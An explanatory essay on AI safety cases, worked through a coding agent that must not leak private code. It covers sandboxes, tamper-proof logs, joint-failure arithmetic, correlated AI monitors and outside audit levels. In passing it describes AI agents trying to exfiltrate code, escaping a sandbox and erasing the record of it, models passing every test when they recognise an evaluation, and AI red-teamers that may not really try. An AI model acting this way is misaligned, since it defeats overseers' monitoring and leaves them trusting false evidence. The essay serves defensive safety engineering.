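Private code can reach an unapproved address directly from the installation or through an approved address. Claim 5 covers the indirect route. Code can escape by the direct route only if the agent or a program it runs tries to send it, which is rare according to claim 3, and the barrier described in claims 1 and 2 fails. Claim 4 lets us apply evidence about the tested system to the one in use.

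Claim 5 may well have the weakest support. The model runs on the vendor's machines, so every private file it reads goes to the vendor by design. None of the company's proofs, tests or sandboxes covers what happens to the files there. The safety case does not remove this risk, but it stops the company from overlooking it among the stronger evidence for the other claims.

The design puts strong guards around a model that nobody can prove much about. Tan credits this idea to Bloomfield and Rushby, who recommended in 2025 that a system's architecture compensate for any component that engineers can assure only weakly. Tan also argues that a proof, a statistical limit and an expert's approval are different kinds of guarantee rather than levels on one scale. The company therefore can't average the five rows into a score, and an excellent proof of claim 1 doesn't make up for poor evidence on claim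 2.

### Which method can support another's assumption

Many of the assumptions in the right-hand column are things that another method can check:

| Assumption | Supporting method | What the company does | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof covers every route out | Sandbox tests | Tries to open other connections from inside the virtual machine | Routes that nobody tried |
| The proof's rule excludes the harmful cases | Evaluation | Has testers look for a leak that obeys the rule | Leaks that nobody thought of |
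| The running framework is the verified one | Provenance | Compares its hash with that of a program built from the verified source | The compiler |
| The tested model is the one in service | Provenance | Asks for proofs of randomly chosen replies | The origin of the vendor's commitment |
| The evaluation log shows every attempt | Sandbox | Records network traffic from outside the virtual machine | Attempts that produce no traffic |
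| The sandbox enforces its rules | Proof | Uses a verified kernel or network filter | The hardware, and whether the rules are the right ones |
| Nobody can forge the records | Sandbox | Keeps the signing keys where the agent cannot reach them | Staff who have access to the keys |

This support is partial, as the last column shows, and it does not guarantee that the pieces work together. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that components that are safe separately can be unsafe when combined. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help cause harm inside an agent that links many tool calls. The company should therefore also test the whole installation. For instance, it could plant a file containing a distinctive sentence and check whether that sentence appears in the outgoing traffic to the registry. This would catch copied text but not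 a paraphrase.

### Circular support

The sandbox stops the agent from altering the traffic log, and the log is the company's main evidence that the sandbox held. If the agent broke out completely, it might also erase the record of its escape, and the company would see the same clean log as if the sandbox had held.

To break the circle, the company needs a record that would survive an escape, such as one kept by its internet provider. Another option is write-once storage, where nobody can change an entry after it is recorded. OpenAI recommended this for agents' transcripts in September 2026, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. Like a hash chain, write-once storage does not protect against entries that were false from the start.

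A less obvious circular argument can arise when AI models test the sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to escape its sandboxes, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. If they find no way out, that is evidence for the sandbox only if they really tried. The argument is circular if the developer's only reason for believing they tried is that they behaved well in the same sandbox. To avoid this, the developer could hide some known flaws in a copy of the sandbox and count how many the models report, or give the same job to human testers.

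Circular arguments are easy to miss in a long safety case. A reviewer can find them by drawing an arrow from each claim to every claim it assumes. If following the arrows leads back to the same claim, at least one claim in the loop needs evidence from outside the loop. The proof of a kernel like seL4 assumes nothing about the agent framework, so the framework's proof can rely on the kernel's proof without creating a loop.

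### The arithmetic of joint failure

A direct leak requires an attempt and a failure of the barrier in the same task. Suppose attempts occur in at most 0.1% of tasks and the barrier would fail in at most 1%. Out of 100,000 tasks, up to 100 then include an attempt and up to 1,000 have a faulty barrier. The number of leaks depends on how far these two groups overlap:

- If attempts and barrier failures are independent, about 1% of the 100 attempts meet a faulty barrier. That makes one leak, a rate of 0.001%.
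- If every attempt happens in a task with a faulty barrier, there are 100 leaks, a rate of 0.1%.

The general formula is

P(leak) = P(attempt) × P(barrier fails, given an attempt)

Checking the barrier during ordinary tasks does not measure the last term, because ordinary tasks hardly ever include an attempt.

The overlap does not have to be complete to matter. Suppose the package server is down during 1% of tasks. Staff then often open a temporary internet connection, so the barrier fails in half of these tasks, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The agent can't find its packages and looks for them elsewhere in 5% of these tasks, compared with 0.05% of the rest. Overall, attempts still occur in 0.1% of tasks and the barrier still fails in 1%. But the leak rate is

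0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0005 × 0.005 = 0.025%

This is about 25 times the figure for independent failures, and nearly all of it comes from the outages.

The company can avoid assuming independence by measuring how often the barrier fails when there is an attempt. By the rule for clean tests, if the barrier blocks all of about 300 attempts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1%. Waiting for 300 natural attempts would take at least 300,000 tasks, so the testers have to provoke them, including during simulated outages. The limit then applies to real attempts only if they are no harder to block than the provoked ones. If that holds, the leak rate is at most 0.1% × 1%, or 0.001%, even if attempts and outages tend to happen at the same time.

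Both limits also have to be right. A method for setting 95% limits sets them too low at most 5% of the time. With two limits, the chance that at least one is too low is therefore at most 10%, so the company can have at least 90% confidence in the pair. Independent data would raise this only to 90.25%. To have 95% confidence in both, the company can set each limit at 97.5%, which takes about 3,700 clean tasks instead of 3,000, and 370 blocked attempts instead of 300.

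All these figures describe the tested system. If there is a probability *d* that a task runs on a different system, the simplest safe rule is to add *d* to the leak rate. With *d* at 0.1%, the total is 0.101%. Almost all of that comes from uncertainty about which system is running, so further tests of the barrier would barely change it.

A more detailed record of the configuration allows a better limit, because a change to one part leaves the evidence about the other part standing:

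| What differs from the tested system | Upper limit on leaks in the affected tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.001% |
| The model only | 1%, because the barrier still blocks at least 99% of attempts |
| The barrier only | 0.1%, because the model still makes few attempts |
| Both | 100% |

If the only doubt is a 0.1% chance that the model was substituted, the company adds 0.1% × 1%, or 0.001%. The total is then 0.002%, or one task in 50,000. This assumes that the other model's attempts are no harder to block, which may be wrong if that model is more capable. If the 0.1% is a 95% confidence limit from random checks, confidence that all three limits hold is at least 85%.

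On these figures, the company has not quite established its top claim of one in 100,000, even before it allows for the vendor. It could check more replies, improve the barrier or make a weaker claim.

### Common causes of failure

Engineers call a single fault that defeats several protections a *common cause*. Suppose the company keeps its approved addresses in one file, and someone adds an address by mistake. Every check that relies on the file then misses the error. The proof still holds, because it assumes the list is correct. The network rules allow connections to the new address, the evaluation doesn't count them as attempts, and the traffic log raises no alarm. The hash confirms only that the tested list is also the one in use.

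The open internet connection in Irregular's test environments did similar damage, since it both removed the barrier and made the tests misleading. Another incident shows the benefit of separate systems. In September 2026, a configuration error let a model that OpenAI was training reach the live internet, but the monitoring still worked. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, it flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. One such case cannot show how often the monitor would succeed.

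Several AI monitors may offer less protection than their number suggests. OpenAI's monitoring combines probes of the model's internal activity, models that review its reasoning and tool use, and agents that investigate whole transcripts. Kim et al. (2025), cited by Tan, compared more than 350 language models and found that their errors were substantially correlated. Among the larger, more accurate models, the correlation was high even between different companies' products. Two monitors that each miss 10% of incidents would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they always missed the same ones.

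The model being tested can be a common cause too if, as Kaur warns, it follows a single policy whenever it detects an evaluation. Suppose an acceptable model always passes. An unsafe model has an 80% chance of recognising the evaluation, and if it does, it passes every test suite. If it doesn't, it has a 50% chance of passing each suite, so its overall chance of passing any one suite is 90%. Someone who treated 20 suites as independent would calculate its chance of passing them all as 0.9^20, or about 12%, and after 20 passes would lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 11%. The correct figure is 44%, because an unsafe model has at least an 80% chance of passing all 20.

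A barrier can also fail for many tasks at once. Suppose an AI system runs 10,000 tasks in a month and attempts a leak in 0.1% of them. If the barrier fails independently in 1% of tasks, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. If there is instead a 1% chance that the barrier is down for the whole month, the chance of any leak is only 1%, but the company should expect about ten leaks if that happens. The average number of leaks is the same in both cases. The difference matters to a company that could survive one small leak but not ten.

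To find common causes, the company can list everything that two or more pieces of evidence share, such as a file, a server, an administrator's account or an AI judge. It can then put an error in each one in a test copy of the installation and see which checks detect it. A second list compiled by different people would have revealed the mistake in the address file.

### What AI developers have borrowed from other industries

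Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that developers could follow every design rule without working out whether their own system was safe. Buhl and colleagues think the flexibility of safety cases suits AI, where methods change too fast for fixed rules. They acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

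In sketches of AI safety cases published in 2024, Anthropic wrote that a mathematical guarantee of a system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It aimed instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

Writing from the older field of safety engineering, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. They tend to start a safety case when a model is finished, and to argue that it can be released because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one step in the argument for its safety.

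The coding agent example supports their point. The proof of the address rule, however careful, did not reveal that private code could leave in search requests to the registry. If the company had begun by listing the ways in which private code could leave, it would probably have thought of those requests and could have restricted them from the start.

Feakins and colleagues also find that arguments linking evidence to claims are missing. One published sketch cites test evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the evidence supports it. The coding agent's case would have the same defect if it concluded that the agent is safe from 3,000 clean tasks alone. It would also need to give reasons to think that the tasks were representative and that the scoring would have caught an attempt.

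Their third complaint concerns *residual risk*, the risk that remains after every precaution. In established practice, a named person has to accept it or pay for further measures. Under British regulation, risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner of a risk may stop only when reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. This principle works for the coding agent, because a manager could compare the risk of a leak at the vendor with the cost of running a model in-house. It helps less with extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear infinite and offer the same principle as a remedy, but no precaution can cost too much if the harm is infinite.

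They also object to splitting the argument into separate cases for different stages, such as one for early training, because decisions at each stage affect the others. But separate cases have some merit, because the safeguards can differ between stages. OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Once the model has broader access, alignment and system-level controls matter more. An argument that depends on cutting off internet access doesn't apply to a product that needs it. Separate cases could share one *hazard log*, the running list of dangers and countermeasures that safety engineers keep, so that a problem found in training stays on the list at release.

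OpenAI's use of safety cases is recent. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not the use of a model inside or outside the company. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

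By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to customers. It said the new requirements were slowing releases. A safety case can therefore have some influence on whether a model advances, but the reviewers OpenAI names are its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board.

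### Four levels of outside audit

A customer of an AI developer usually can't check the developer's safety case, because much of the evidence is confidential. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine it and state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with rough estimates from January 2026 of cost and of when each could be ready:

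| Level | Evidence | What the audit can still miss | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks of the auditors' own tests on several versions of a system, plus the company's documents and statements | Abilities that take great effort to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already feasible; $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, and staff interviews; auditors repeat some internal tests and check that the audited model is the deployed one | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
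| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous monitoring, full access to all models, records of computing use, and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs built with formally verified tools, unannounced inspections, and several audit teams with no shared dependencies | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

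The later dates depend on heavy investment starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

AAL-1 consists largely of evaluation, and much of the rest is what the developer tells the auditors. The higher levels add provenance tracking and then formal proof, as the auditors stop assuming the developer is honest. AAL-4 requires separate teams as a defence against failures with a common cause, since two teams that use the same monitoring software could both miss a hidden training run.

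For the coding agent, the levels matter most to claim 4. An AAL-1 report on the vendor would give the company little reason to believe that the tested model is the one in service, whereas auditors at AAL-2 check this directly. The vendor may still change a filter, a tool or the way it routes requests after the audit. Brundage and colleagues call this *configuration drift* and propose that an audit finding lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stops being true.

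The level describes how far to trust the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The scheme is a proposal without a track record, and nobody has measured how many more problems an AAL-2 audit finds than an AAL-1 audit. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research. They have relevant experience, but their employers could gain from demand for audits.

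### Arguments written to justify a decision

A company that has already decided to release a product can easily commission an argument for releasing it. Safety engineers call such a document "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues report a related criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That is a fair description of good practice, but it does not help if a company starts writing its safety case a week before launch.

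One safeguard is to fix the criteria before anyone sees the results. Suppose the company's 3,000 test tasks had produced two attempts instead of none. The 95% upper limit on the attempt rate would be 0.21%, above the company's threshold of 0.1%, so claim 3 would fail. Someone would probably argue that the two attempts were harmless and should not count. If the company had written down its scoring rule and threshold beforehand, it would have to record any change to them.

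Tan applied such a rule to the design of part of an aircraft wing. The calculated stresses looked good, but the evidence that the calculation was accurate enough did not meet a standard Tan had set in advance. The stress criteria therefore did not pass automatically, and an engineer had to make the judgement. Tan ran the study himself, so it shows that the procedure can work, but not that it withstands commercial pressure.

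Critics and defenders mention independent review more than any other safeguard, but it is worth little if the company can choose a lenient reviewer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry. From AAL-3 upwards, they want someone other than the audited company to fund the audit.

Reviewers also need to look beyond the finished document. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) combine interviews about how people built a system with an examination of its results, because each alone gives an incomplete picture. They tried the method on a firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing-allocation tool. They report early evidence that it finds problems specific to each system, but neither system was a frontier model.

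There is less agreement about whether somebody should write the opposing argument, or *risk case*, that the system is too dangerous. An influential 2024 proposal for AI safety cases, by Clymer and colleagues, suggested reviewing the safety case and risk case together. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. This history is a reason for caution, but it does not show that an opposing argument would be useless for AI. The company could try the idea with little effort by asking someone outside the project to write one page on how private code is most likely to escape.

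The company should also decide in advance what findings after release would invalidate the safety case. If the outside traffic log shows even one connection to an unapproved address in December, the company should stop the agent and not restart it until someone has explained which of the five claims was false.
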